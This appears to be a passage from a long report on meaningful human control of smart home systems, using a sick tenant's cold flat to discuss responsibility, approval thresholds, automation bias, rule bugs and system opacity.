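The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain. Car makers define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car is meant to work. A human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. For example, a hammer can injure a person, but it ought to be used only on nails. Designers would interview the people affected, write down which reasons matter in which circumstances, and build in limits, as some aircraft prevent a pilot from commanding a manoeuvre outside safe bounds.

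The controller can set the flat to 15 degrees, and nobody has written down whether it should. A minimum of, say, 18 degrees in an occupied bedroom would have protected the tenant without a sensor to detect illness. It would also cost the landlord money on nights when the tenant is well, so somebody has to decide on it openly. The group expects the boundaries of the moral domain to remain blurred because people disagree about morals, and it wants people rather than software to decide when to depart from those boundaries.

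People and software also need compatible representations of their task, their surroundings and each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous when the driver thinks the car is in control while its software has left control to the driver. Similarly, the sick tenant believes the assistant will warm the room if he needs it, so he stays in bed and waits. The software has received no complaint, so it registers him as comfortable. His daughter's app also shows "comfortable", based on a thermostat in the hall.

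A display showing the bedroom temperature and stating that the heating does not account for health would correct some of this. Software could also infer what people want from their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The group doubts that this is enough on its own, because the method assumes that people plan rationally, and they often do not. It is hard, for example, to infer what a man with a high fever wants when he lies still under a thin blanket.

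The third property concerns who can act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. In symbols,

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

The ability to control a system includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver with final authority over a self-driving car may have lost track of the road or be out of practice, and so be unable to use that authority well. Likewise, a manager who approves the software's list of job candidates without assessing any of them has authority over hiring but doesn't really exercise it.

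On the cold night the tenant knows what is wrong but can't raise the temperature, so it would be unfair to blame him for the cold room. The landlord can raise it but doesn't know that the tenant is ill. A button by the bed that restores 20 degrees until morning would give the tenant the authority to act on what he knows. Under the tracing condition, the landlord's ignorance doesn't excuse him, because he chose the schedule and could have found out whom it would affect. Without that condition, the rule could be misread to mean that the less he knows about his tenant, the less ability he has and the less responsibility he should bear.

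The fourth property requires explicit links in both directions between what the system does and the people behind it. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and anyone who later investigates an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it. The group acknowledges that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. It argues that even if everyone had decided responsibly, tracing would fail if no one could later establish who had decided what.

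The controller's log for the night might read "23:00, heating reduced, schedule 4". To be useful, it would also need to record that the landlord created schedule 4 in October, and that a manager at the supplier approved a design allowing settings below 18 degrees in occupied rooms. The forward link would mean warning the landlord, when he entered 15 degrees, of what that temperature could do to an elderly tenant. Such a log is difficult to keep when many people and devices contribute to one result. The last property also cannot make up for the lack of the others, because even a perfect log would identify the landlord only after the tenant had spent the night in the cold.

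The group holds that a system completely lacking any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four may still fall short. It also claims that improving any of them to some extent will improve tracking or tracing. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it on a working system, and it leaves open how much of each property is enough.

### Umbrello's method for the home

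Umbrello (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems*, proposes using value sensitive design, an approach from human-computer interaction that bases engineering requirements on people's values. It involves three investigations, which designers repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they read the literature and work out who is affected and which values may be at stake. In the empirical investigation, they interview and survey those people to find out whether they hold these values. In the technical investigation, they examine how the technology supports or restricts those values.

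Designers then translate each value into a norm and each norm into requirements. For the flat, the value might be health, the norm "keep the bedroom warm enough for someone who is ill", and the requirements a minimum temperature of 18 degrees and a bedside button. Designers can also work backwards from an existing setting to the norm it serves. For the current 15-degree schedule, they would find only "minimise fuel costs".

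Umbrello also borrows the distinction between proximal and distal reasons from research on automated vehicles. Proximal reasons are intentions close to the moment of action, such as wanting the lights dimmer now. Distal reasons are longer-term aims, such as saving energy or obeying privacy law, and may belong to a company or a state. A system that serves only proximal reasons can undermine distal ones. In his example, Mary tells her assistant to play music at full volume, but it stops at 40 per cent because the law where she lives limits noise after 11 p.m. Umbrello counts this as tracking, because the system responds to the law and to the designers who programmed it in.

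Umbrello's real-world example is a Ring doorbell camera. In July 2019 an Alabama man, John Baker Orange, bought one to protect his home. A few weeks later, a stranger's voice came through it, commenting on his children as they played basketball outside. Orange sued, complaining that Ring had not built in two-factor authentication, a second check at login, or pushed owners to choose strong passwords. A Ring spokesperson said the company had no evidence of an intrusion into its own systems. Umbrello argues that Orange did not understand that outsiders could get in, and that the company's design had given him little reason to suspect it. The camera detected movement well enough, but its weak login defeated its purpose of keeping his family safe.

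The method is less convincing at showing that a system tracks someone's reasons. Mary's assistant orders three times her usual amount of broccoli, and the bill shocks her. Umbrello suggests that the order may reflect her recent purchases or the diet she logged in a fitness app, so it seems to respond to her reasons either way. But almost any order will fit some reason a shopper can think of afterwards. Nozick's test is whether the assistant would have bought less if she had not changed her diet, and the story gives no way to tell. Umbrello does not think that matching her reasons is enough for meaningful control, and wants the assistant to explain the order, at least to specialists who could pass the explanation on.

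He also acknowledges that he has shown only that the approach makes sense in principle. It still needs case studies of real devices. The empirical investigation would probably matter most in the flat, because a designer who spent an hour with the tenant in January would learn that the tenant cannot change the heating.

### What the critics say

Some critics find the concept too vague to use. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes it as still vague and contested in law, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite complaints that it is ill-defined and ignores the context in which people operate systems. The two conditions and four properties partly address these criticisms, since they can be used to identify what is wrong with the daughter's approval button, while the instruction to "keep a human involved" cannot. But the definitions still depend on words such as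 "relevant" and "proper". Negligence law also relies on an open phrase, "reasonable care", but courts have clarified its meaning over many cases. Smart homes have no comparable body of cases yet, so suppliers have considerable freedom to decide that they have complied.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so the relevant reasons may belong to designers, legislators or others along the chain instead of the user. They accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. If the landlord's reasons are the relevant ones, the 15-degree schedule tracks them perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that they put the word "relevant" in the definition deliberately, because whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, and people can agree on the condition while disagreeing about whether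 a particular system meets it.

This is honest, but it limits what an engineer can do alone. Nobody can certify that the heating tracks the right reasons until somebody has ranked the landlord's savings against the tenant's health. The ranking is easy in the case of pneumonia but harder when two healthy residents prefer different temperatures. Umbrello adds that the state's reasons, expressed in law, will probably outrank the resident's, a tension he leaves for others to examine.

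A further difficulty is that the word "reason" has two meanings. It can refer to what actually motivates a person, or to a consideration that really counts in favour of an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of moral reasons, which suggests the second meaning. Umbrello defines reasons as anything that can prompt and demonstrate human behaviour, such as objectives and strategies, which is much closer to the first. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sets out to resolve an ambiguity in the theory as currently stated.

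Suppose the sick tenant, worried about being a nuisance, asks the assistant to turn the heating off. A system that tracks his actual wishes will obey and leave him cold, while one that tracks good reasons will refuse, but then its designers are judging what is good for an adult in his own bedroom. Neither reading works for every case. A reasonable compromise is to treat a competent person's wishes about his own life as strong reasons in themselves, and to give less weight to wishes that burden somebody else. The assistant could then tell the tenant how cold the room will get, ask him once more, and do as he says. The landlord's wish to save fuel would carry much less weight, because the tenant would be the one left cold. Somebody would still have to judge whether a tenant with a high fever is competent.

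Command might also be a better aim than control. Armies distinguish the two. A commander sets the objective and limits and remains answerable for the outcome, while subordinates work out the details. This seems to suit a home, where the tenant wants to say "keep me warm and don't waste money" and leave the rest to the system. It also fits the theory, since such an objective is a distal reason in Umbrello's sense.

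But command in an army relies on subordinates who understand what the commander meant, can refuse an unlawful order, and can be punished. A heating controller provides none of these safeguards, so the tracking condition has to cover what a good subordinate would have noticed. Command also presupposes that the right person holds it. In the flat, the landlord commands the heating at night, and does so effectively. Using the word "command" would help the tenant only if it also changed who sets the objective.

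### When an AI agent makes the plan

All these difficulties become more serious when an AI agent makes the choices. Suppose the daughter connects an outside agent to the flat and asks it to keep her father comfortable and the bills low.

The agent could improve tracking. If the tenant mutters that he has a fever, the agent may warm the bedroom, which no fixed schedule would do. But its plans vary, and on another night it may decide that he needs less heat because he has gone to bed early. Tests of its past plans are therefore only limited evidence of what it will do in future. To show that the agent tracks the tenant's health, a supplier would have to try many versions of the same evening, changing the illness, the wording and the weather one at a time, and check that the heating changes when it should.

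The tracing condition is hard to meet here because knowledge is divided. The company that trained the model understands its general abilities but knows nothing about this flat. The platform's engineers know which commands they block. The daughter knows her father's health but not how the agent plans. The condition requires at least one person who can understand both what the system can do and how it may affect people, and three people who each know only part of this do not obviously satisfy it. Someone, most plausibly at the firm that sells the agent for home use, would have to bring that knowledge together.

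Some practical measures based on the four properties can help in the meantime. The 18-degree minimum can be set in the heating controller, where the agent can't change it, like Google's block on unlocking doors. The log can store the daughter's instruction next to the plan the agent made from it. The tenant can have a bedside button that overrides the agent, the schedule and the landlord until morning.

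## How people direct and supervise smart systems

A bedside button helps the tenant only while he is awake and knows that something is wrong. The rest of the time, he and his daughter have to control the flat less directly, by approving actions, watching what the system does, setting rules in advance, or deciding which devices to have. Each of these takes less work than the one before, but a mistake can also continue for longer before anybody notices.

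Airline pilots have long supervised automatic systems as well as flying by hand. Stephanidis and colleagues call hands-on flying inner-loop control and supervising the flight systems outer-loop control. To hold 10,000 feet in the inner loop, a pilot watches the altimeter and keeps correcting. In the outer loop, she enters 10,000 feet and the autopilot makes the corrections. A tenant does much the same when he stops turning a radiator valve and sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. He still chooses the temperature, but now he also has to notice if the room never reaches it. Researchers call a person who takes part in each decision "in the loop" and one who supervises and can step in "on the loop".

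The same person can be close to one part of a task and far from another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. These match the flat's steps of sensing, inferring, choosing and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The fall sensor, for example, might sense and infer automatically but leave the daughter to choose whether to ring the neighbour, who then acts in person. With an ordinary electric lock, the tenant does everything except turn the bolt.

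Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation mainly by how it affects the people who remain involved, because automation changes their work as well as replacing some of it. They treat the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision as secondary criteria. This ordering is useful in the flat. If an app shows the daughter only "comfortable", she still makes the heating decision entirely herself, but she has to base it on a conclusion she cannot check.

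### From the wall switch to refusal

The closest control in the flat is the wall switch. The tenant presses it, sees which light comes on, and presses again if it was the wrong one. Connecting a device to a network can make this control less straightforward. The technology magazine PCQuest describes a ceiling fan that people can run from an app, a remote or a voice assistant. If someone turns it off at the wall, its electronics lose power too, and the fan disconnects from the network. Guests will use the switch anyway, because they expect it to control the fan.

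Some relays avoid this by letting the wall switch send a signal instead of cutting the power. The fan stays connected, and visitors can use the switch they know. But another device must then interpret the signal, so the switch may do nothing when the home's controller is down. A stop command that has to go through a company's servers will also fail when the internet is down, so the bedside button should work without an internet connection.

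With approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree before acting. This suits actions that are rare, costly and able to wait, such as ordering a new boiler part, but not actions needed immediately, such as turning on the hall light for someone already walking down the hall.

Under supervision with override, the system acts without waiting, and a person can stop, reverse or replace what it does. This works only if

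time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene < time until serious harm.

Human override is best kept for slow, reversible actions. A flat cools over several hours, so an alert when the bedroom drops below 18 degrees gives the daughter time to act, provided she is awake. If the system unlocks the front door for a stranger, he may be inside before her app loads. A gas leak may leave even less time, so the valve closes automatically. The problem is worst in automated cars, because the driver and the software may have to hand control back and forth while the car is moving.

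People set rules and permissions in advance. A rule specifies an action, such as dimming the lights at eleven, while a permission specifies a range, such as letting an agent set the heating anywhere from 18 to 22 degrees but never letting it unlock the door. Permissions are usually better for controlling an agent because they also cover plans that nobody foresaw. Someone still has to foresee the circumstances, though, since a range that suits a healthy man may be wrong when he has pneumonia.

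Refusing a device is the most distant form of control and also the most reliable, since a camera that nobody installed can't record anything. Refusing only some functions often means losing others. PCQuest reports that owners of some iRobot vacuum cleaners can stop the transmission of mapping data, but they then can't send the robot to a particular room or keep it out of one. A company can also withdraw a service, as Daikin did in April 2024 when it closed the cloud service behind an older controller for its heating and cooling equipment and moved users to a newer platform. Tenants have even less choice over a heating controller that belongs to their landlord, because they can't remove it.

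### When a system should act without asking

The tenant would often prefer the system to act without asking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out when it should. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The researchers first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

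The user either wants the service or does not, and the program either acts or does nothing, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz assigns a value to each, weights it by its probability, and has the program take whichever option has the higher expected value. The calculation is simpler if doing nothing is worth zero. Let B be the benefit of acting when the system has read the person rightly, C the cost of acting when it has not, and p the system's confidence that it has. The expected value of acting is then

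pB − (1 − p)C,

and this is greater than zero when

p > C/(B + C).

Suppose a wanted light is worth 1 to the tenant and an unwanted one does 1 unit of harm. The system should switch the light on when its confidence that he wants it exceeds 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Unlocking the front door for him saves a small effort, also worth 1, but unlocking it for a stranger might do 99 units of harm. The threshold is then 99/(1 + 99), or 0.99, which is higher only because a mistake would do more harm.

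B is the difference in value between acting and doing nothing, which matters when doing nothing is dangerous. If the tenant has fallen, calling the neighbour might be worth 99 compared with leaving him on the floor, while a needless call might do a harm of 1. The threshold then drops to 0.01, and the fall sensor described earlier would just pass, since a little over 1 per cent of its alarms are real. Raising the alarm can therefore be right even when nearly 99 in 100 alarms are false. But this holds only while a false alarm does little harm. After many needless calls the neighbour may stop coming, and then even a true alarm is worth much less.

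The formula also depends on the confidence figure being accurate. Suppose the lock's software unlocks the door whenever it reports a confidence of 0.99, but is right only 95 times in 100. The average value of each unlocking is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so the household loses even though the threshold was correct. A supplier therefore has to compare the software's reported confidence with what people in real homes turned out to want.

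Horvitz also considers having the system ask first. Suppose a question reduces the value of the outcome by q, whatever the answer, and the person answers promptly and correctly. Asking is then worth pB − q. It is better than doing nothing when p is above q/B, and better than acting without asking when p is below 1 − q/C. With q at 0.2, the results for the three examples are as follows.

| Action | B | C | Act above, if asking is impossible | Ask between |
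|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the hall light | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Unlock the front door | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.2 and 0.998 |
| Call the neighbour after a possible fall | 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 and 0.8 |

If the system can ask the tenant first, it should almost never operate the lock without asking. The light is different at 3 a.m., when a spoken question would fully wake the tenant and q might be 0.6. The system should then ask only if its confidence is both above 0.6 and below 0.4, which is impossible, so it should never ask and should use the 0.5 threshold to decide whether to act.

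The calculation for the fall assumes that the man will answer, but he may be unable to if he has hit his head. If a speaker asks whether he is all right and picks up no reply, the system should treat the silence as permission to call the neighbour. For the front door, it should treat silence as a refusal. LookOut also treated silence as a refusal. It waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That default was right for a calendar, but in a fall sensor it could leave someone on the floor all night.

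LookOut had other features worth copying. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the user to finish. Similarly, an agent could turn a hall light on at 10 per cent, which is often enough if someone wants light and a minor nuisance if not. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds, for asking and for acting. In manual mode, they could have the program mark when it would have acted. A household could run an agent this way for a fortnight before giving it any permissions.

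Horvitz collected data on how long several users read a message before they wanted the calendar, but he doesn't report testing whether people did better with LookOut than without it. His setting was also easier than a home, because LookOut handled one person's email and a wrong guess briefly annoyed only that person. In the flat, the landlord may get the benefit B while the tenant bears the cost C, and the formula doesn't specify whose values to use.

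### The burden of approval

Asking people to approve every action keeps them in charge but can take a lot of their time. Suppose the assistant takes 300 actions a day, counting every light, lock and heating adjustment, and the tenant needs 10 seconds to read and answer each request. Answering them all would take him 50 minutes a day, with a request arriving about every three minutes over 16 waking hours. If the assistant asked about only six actions a day, he would need one minute.

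Even that comparison makes the first arrangement look better than it is, because interruptions are disruptive beyond the seconds they last. PCQuest gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, where cleaning the roller for five minutes once a month is quite different from dealing with five one-minute interruptions in a working day.

Someone has to choose which six actions the system asks the tenant about. Under the threshold, these would be actions for which a mistake would have serious consequences and the system is not confident enough. In the flat they might include admitting an unfamiliar visitor, turning the heating off in winter, sharing a recording and switching off an alarm. The other 294 actions go ahead without a question, so they need limits set in advance and a record that someone can read later. The supplier's choice of these six probably affects the tenant more than any of his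 answers.

Asking people less often does not guarantee that they will think about the answer. The daughter who approved "saving mode" on 40 evenings in a row received only one request a day.

PCQuest proposes measuring a smart device by its "autonomy", the number of operations it completes successfully unattended divided by the number it attempts. This improves on judging devices by their lists of features, and a household could calculate it for a robot vacuum by counting the runs in which someone had to rescue it. The measure works less well for heating. A controller that cooled a sick man's bedroom every night would score perfectly because it followed its schedule and nobody intervened.

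### A thermostat that learned from a visit

The Nest thermostat brought a learning system into ordinary American homes in October 2011. It cost $249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It drew up a schedule from its owner's adjustments in about a week and kept revising that schedule. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to a temperature for an empty home.

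In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, the main user also kept a three-week diary of comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it. Most participants were satisfied overall, though largely because of the display, the phone app and the record of energy use. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of adjusting it. With the new one, she could turn off the air conditioning from her phone when she knew the house would be empty.

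The learning features were less successful. In February, one man reported that the thermostat worked well and seemed to understand what temperature he liked. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down. The thermostat treated this as a daily routine. He complained that it was "too controlling and not enough adaptive to our immediate needs".

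Turning the dial on an old thermostat changes only the current setting. On the Nest, it also changed the schedule for later days, and the user couldn't prevent this without switching the learning off altogether. His override should have solved the problem, but it left him with a new schedule to correct. It was good evidence that the family wanted a cooler house during the visit, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted in the weeks after it.

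Other participants could not work out what the thermostat was learning or how it used what it learned. Some became unsure whether it was saving energy, although many had bought it for that reason. An explanation of its schedule might have helped them supervise the thermostat.

Of the 19 main users, 18 were men, and most of the participants were technically skilled, fairly affluent and keen on new devices. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often such problems occur, but it does suggest that incompetence is not the only cause. A tenant who did not choose his thermostat and has never seen its app would probably have more trouble correcting it. The study also covers only the first version of one product, and later thermostats may be better at distinguishing a visit from a habit.

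### Rules that do something else

The daughter could write the rules herself instead of relying on learned schedules. Trigger-action programming lets people without training write rules in the form "if this happens, do that". *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) tested whether 153 people online could predict what a series of ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, which involved the order of steps, timing, or mistaken expectations about the system. For most classes, participants found a rule's behaviour harder to predict when it contained the bug.

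A rule can sound sensible and still contain a timing bug. Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, point out that earlier work had neglected the difference between states, which last, and events, which happen at one moment. "The bedroom is below 18 degrees" describes a state, while "the bedroom drops below 18 degrees" describes an event.

Suppose the daughter writes, "If the bedroom drops below 18 degrees and my father is at home, turn on the heating." At four o'clock, the temperature drops to 17 while he is out shopping. The platform checks the rule and does nothing because he is not at home. When he returns at five, the room is still at 17, but the heating stays off because the temperature has already dropped below 18. To see what was wrong, she would have to know that her platform starts a rule only when an event happens, in this case the drop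 below 18.

Rules that each work alone can cause trouble together. Two rules with the same trigger might lock and unlock the same door, so that a resident believes it is locked when it isn't. The researchers who give this example surveyed 447 people about finding and fixing such errors and about writing policies, which state how devices should behave. The share who wrote a suitable policy ranged from zero in some scenarios to over 90 per cent in others. Participants also did not always object to the patterns that checking tools flag as undesirable. A tool can detect two conflicting rules but not a condition the author forgot, such as "only after midnight" in a rule that messages a tenant's daughter when the hall light comes on.

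AI agents that write automations on request make this research more relevant, even though it predates them. The daughter no longer has to write the rule, but she still has to judge whether it does what she asked. Her task is close to the one in the 2019 study, where people read rules that somebody else had written. If the agent describes the rule in fluent English, she may check the description instead of the rule, and in the heating example the description would probably sound right.

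### Why supervisors miss errors

Licklider had already noticed that some operators were left with whatever tasks engineers could not automate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such jobs go badly. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also expect that person to take over when the machine fails, usually when the task is hardest and the person has had little recent practice. A very reliable system may therefore need better-trained supervisors than one that often breaks down.

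Supervising a smart system alternates between boredom and overload. Most days there is nothing to do, and when an emergency comes, it is seldom one that anyone has rehearsed. Suppose the assistant in a relative's flat takes about 9,000 actions a month and makes one serious mistake. Checking every action at 10 seconds each would take 25 hours. Nobody will do that, and a person who tried would probably stop paying attention long before the mistake appeared.

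People deal with this by relying on the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it adequately. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, as when the daughter approves a lower temperature because the app recommends it. It can also lead someone not to act, as when the app shows no alert and she doesn't ring her father, even though he sounded ill the day before.

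Relying on a system that is usually right is often sensible, and she could not run two households otherwise. It is a mistake to rely on it just as much when the stakes are higher or when she has information that the software lacks. She can also rely on a system too little. If the fall sensor raises 73 false alarms a year, she may come to ignore its alarms while still assuming that no alarm means no fall.

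In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) counts overreliance and automation bias among the central problems of generative AI, because its fluent, human-like output can strongly influence what people think and do. People may also lose meaningful control as they come to see the software as a collaborator instead of a tool. Xu lists older problems of automation that AI may reproduce, such as operators losing track of what is going on. The chapter is a review and does not measure how much each problem matters in a home.

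Paying more attention would not always help. The daughter might watch the door lock closely and still be too slow to stop it, and the tenant on the cold night had no authority to act on what he knew. More alerts would make them both more worried without giving them more control.

The best-known statistical evidence on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled the results of many experiments. Tong describes the pattern it found as a paradox. Teams of people and AI tend to do worse than the AI alone at making judgements and decisions, but they tend to gain from working together when creating content or formulating problems. Adding a person to a decision can therefore make the average result worse, perhaps because people override good advice and accept bad advice.

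This is a serious objection to putting a person into every decision and assuming that it helps, but a weaker one to human oversight in general. An average can hide a rare catastrophe that a supervisor prevented, and oversight exists partly to prevent catastrophes. The experiments also require answers that can be scored as better or worse. Whether a thump was a fall has a right answer, and the daughter should probably defer to a well-tested sensor on that question. But software can't know better than her father how warm he wants his bedroom. The experiments also predate the agents now entering homes, so the effect may now be larger or smaller.

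### Which remedies have evidence

The best-tested remedies concern rules, perhaps because researchers can score a rule as right or wrong. With AutoTap, a person states what should always or never be true, such as "the window is never open while the heating is on". The software translates this into formal logic, then writes rules that guarantee it or repairs existing ones. In a user study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes with AutoTap than when they wrote trigger-action rules themselves. It would help with the rule about the cold bedroom, since the daughter could ask for the result she wanted and leave events and states to the software, but it would not correct her if she asked for the wrong result.

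Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, tested a tool that highlights possible problems in a set of rules and lets people step through what the rules would do. It helped people find and understand problems that are hard to see on existing platforms. The study was exploratory and had only 15 participants, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

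Trace2TAP comes closest to solving the problem of the pregnant daughter's visit. It examines a log of sensor readings and what people switched by hand, then proposes rules that would have done the same switching. When somebody reverses an automation, it proposes a changed rule that the person can accept or decline, whereas the Nest changed its schedule without asking. The researchers developed the system in ten offices and tested it in seven more, where participants often selected the rules it ranked highest. Some also chose rules that scored worse on standard measures of accuracy, because they cared about other things. The method still needs a trial in homes, where, unlike in offices, a tenant may be asleep or a landlord may pay for the heating.

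Yang and Newman proposed three remedies from their interviews but did not test them in that study. "Exception flagging" would let a person mark an adjustment as temporary, so that the system does not treat a change made for a visit as routine. "Incidental intelligibility" would let people learn how the system works as they use it. "Constrained engagement" would involve them in limited ways instead of requiring constant attention. Exception flagging is easy to try. A thermostat could offer "just for today" whenever someone turns the dial, though the person would still have to remember to choose it.

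Shneiderman argues more broadly that more automation need not mean less human control. As Tong explains, he treats them as two separate scales and wants designers to aim high on both. A digital camera does this by automating focus and exposure while leaving the photographer in control of the picture. It is a good example partly because the photographer sees the result at once and can take another picture. For heating that runs overnight, a designer would have to add that feedback, perhaps with a bedroom sensor that wakes someone before the room gets dangerously cold.

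The action threshold, the short list of approvals and the locally wired button are based on arithmetic and engineering judgement, and a supplier could test them together inexpensively. It could install the same assistant in two groups of flats, with residents in one group asked to approve every action and those in the other asked about only six kinds. It could then introduce a few harmless faults, such as a lamp that comes on at noon or a blind that stays down all morning, and record how many the residents noticed and corrected and how many minutes they spent. The results would show whether the shorter list gives residents more control or only fewer interruptions. Residents would have to agree to the test beforehand.

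## What people can know about a system's reasons

An assistant that asks the tenant about six actions a day takes hundreds of others without asking. To supervise those, he or his daughter has to be able to find out what it did and why, so the system has to be transparent in the sense of open to inspection. Stephanidis and colleagues also use "transparent" to mean so smooth that nobody notices the system, and trying to achieve that often makes the system harder to inspect.

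### The cost of not noticing

A computer can disappear physically, when a manufacturer builds it into a wall or furniture, or mentally, when people stop paying attention to it. Either way, the usual cues are missing, and Stephanidis and colleagues ask how designers can still give people feedback and let them recover from errors.

A fall sensor behind a ceiling panel is physically hidden, but a visiting nurse could at least learn from a label by the door that it is there. The hall thermostat is in plain view, but the tenant stopped looking at it years ago, and a label would not change that.

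Making a system smoother can also hide its faults. Suppose the fall sensor normally sends sounds to the supplier's servers for analysis, but uses a cruder program of its own when the internet connection fails. An engineer who wants a seamless product will have the sensor switch programs without notifying the tenant. If the connection is down for two hours, he won't know that the sensor will miss falls it would usually catch. Even a quieter lock removes information if he used to hear the old bolt clunk from his bed and know that the door was locked.

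In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Chalmers and MacColl drew attention to the alternative of showing people a system's joins and gaps so that they can work with them. For example, the signal bars on a mobile phone show people when reception is poor, so they walk to the window. In the flat, a floor plan could mark the corner of the bathroom that the fall sensor does not cover, and the daughter could have a pull cord fitted there.

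The two aims are therefore partly compatible. A system can stay in the background on ordinary nights, answer when somebody asks, and alert people when its abilities change. But somebody has to decide beforehand which changes justify an interruption, and a designer whose employer counts complaints about interruptions will probably choose few.

### Five sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of learned models.

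The supplier of the fall sensor may deliberately keep its method of classifying thumps secret so that competitors can't copy it. The supplier may also use that excuse to hide that it tested the sensor only on young volunteers. An independent auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can deal with either case.

People without technical knowledge can't work out a system's reasons on their own, even when the company hides nothing. Anyone may read the code of an open-source platform such as Home Assistant, but a tenant who can't understand it benefits only if someone competent reads it for them.

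Learned models can be too complex even for experts to understand. One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe a seven as a horizontal bar on top of a diagonal line, but the network does not break the task into parts like these. Training adjusts many numerical weights until most of the answers are right, and an engineer who prints out the weights will not find a bar or a diagonal among them. Even if a law forced the supplier to publish its fall detector in full, the supplier's own engineers might still be unable to say why the detector classified Tuesday's thump as a dropped book.

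Smart ecosystems add two more sources. One is that the computer is out of sight. A woman whose bank turns down her loan knows there was a decision to ask about, but a tenant who wakes up cold may blame an old radiator and not think to ask for the controller's reasons.

The other is that no single party sees the whole chain from sensor to action. Suppose the tenant falls in the kitchen at 2:10 a.m. The sensor maker's program labels the sound "object dropped, kitchen". The platform passes on the label but not the recording. An agent from another company reads the label, along with the daughter's instruction not to wake her for minor things, and does not call her. The sensor maker can explain the label, the platform can show that it delivered it, and the daughter knows what she meant by "minor things". Nobody has the recording, the label and the instruction together. The work is split in a similar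 way when outside agents connect to Google Home.

The problem is older than these products. In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, a 2001 essay from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Bellotti and Edwards criticised a framework for building context-aware systems, which adapt to what they sense about people and places. The framework put sensing and inference into ready-made components, separate from the applications that acted on the results. Programmers could reuse the components, which saved them a good deal of work. But an application built this way has no record of how its inputs were produced, so it cannot usefully explain them to its user. Bellotti and Edwards concluded that designers would often have to alter the components, which is difficult when a different company owns each one.

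### What a system can show

Bellotti and Edwards illustrate the stakes with a household thermostat. It can measure the temperature but not whether the room is too hot, since a woman who has just come back from a jog may find her usual setting uncomfortable. With an ordinary thermostat, she can see the setting and lower it. If the room is sweltering and the display shows a reasonable setting, she can also work out that the air conditioning has broken down. They then imagine a thermostat in an unknown place, with no display. Even if the cooling were perfectly engineered, she could neither adjust it nor diagnose a fault.

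They conclude that systems which act on inferences must be able to show people "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". For the fall in the kitchen, the system would have to show that there was a noise at 2:10, that a program had matched it to a falling object, and that the agent had not called anyone. The daughter could then see at once that the conclusion was based only on sound.

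Under the essay's design principles, a system should tell users what it can currently do and how it interprets the situation, give them feedback, disclose who is acting and what they are doing, and give users control. The disclosure applies to people as well as machines. If the daughter reads the record of her father's nights, he should be able to see that she has. Bellotti and Edwards mention a system at Apple that played a sound whenever somebody on the network opened one of a user's public folders. Some people who had willingly shared their folders were still disturbed to hear how often strangers looked through them.

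These arguments all rest on examples, and some of the reasoning is dated. Bellotti and Edwards doubted that software could infer what people want well enough to act for them, and a current agent that warms the bedroom when it hears a cough does better than they expected. But their case for disclosure does not depend on that doubt, because an agent that guesses better will act on more of its guesses, and the tenant will have more to check.

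People usually want to know why a system did one thing or failed to do another. When the system follows fixed rules, software can answer by tracing an event back to its trigger. One research prototype did this for a room full of devices. When somebody asked about a light, it showed the cause next to options to undo the action or open the light's controls. A household product could easily do the same, so the tenant wouldn't have to learn the reason on one screen and find the switch on another.

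"Why not" questions can bring out flaws that nobody had thought about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fall sensor gives each thump a score: its loudness on a scale of ten, plus two points for every full minute without movement afterwards. It raises the alarm at ten points. In the kitchen the thump had a loudness of 6, and the sensor detected movement again after one minute, so the score was

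6 + (2 × 1) = 8.

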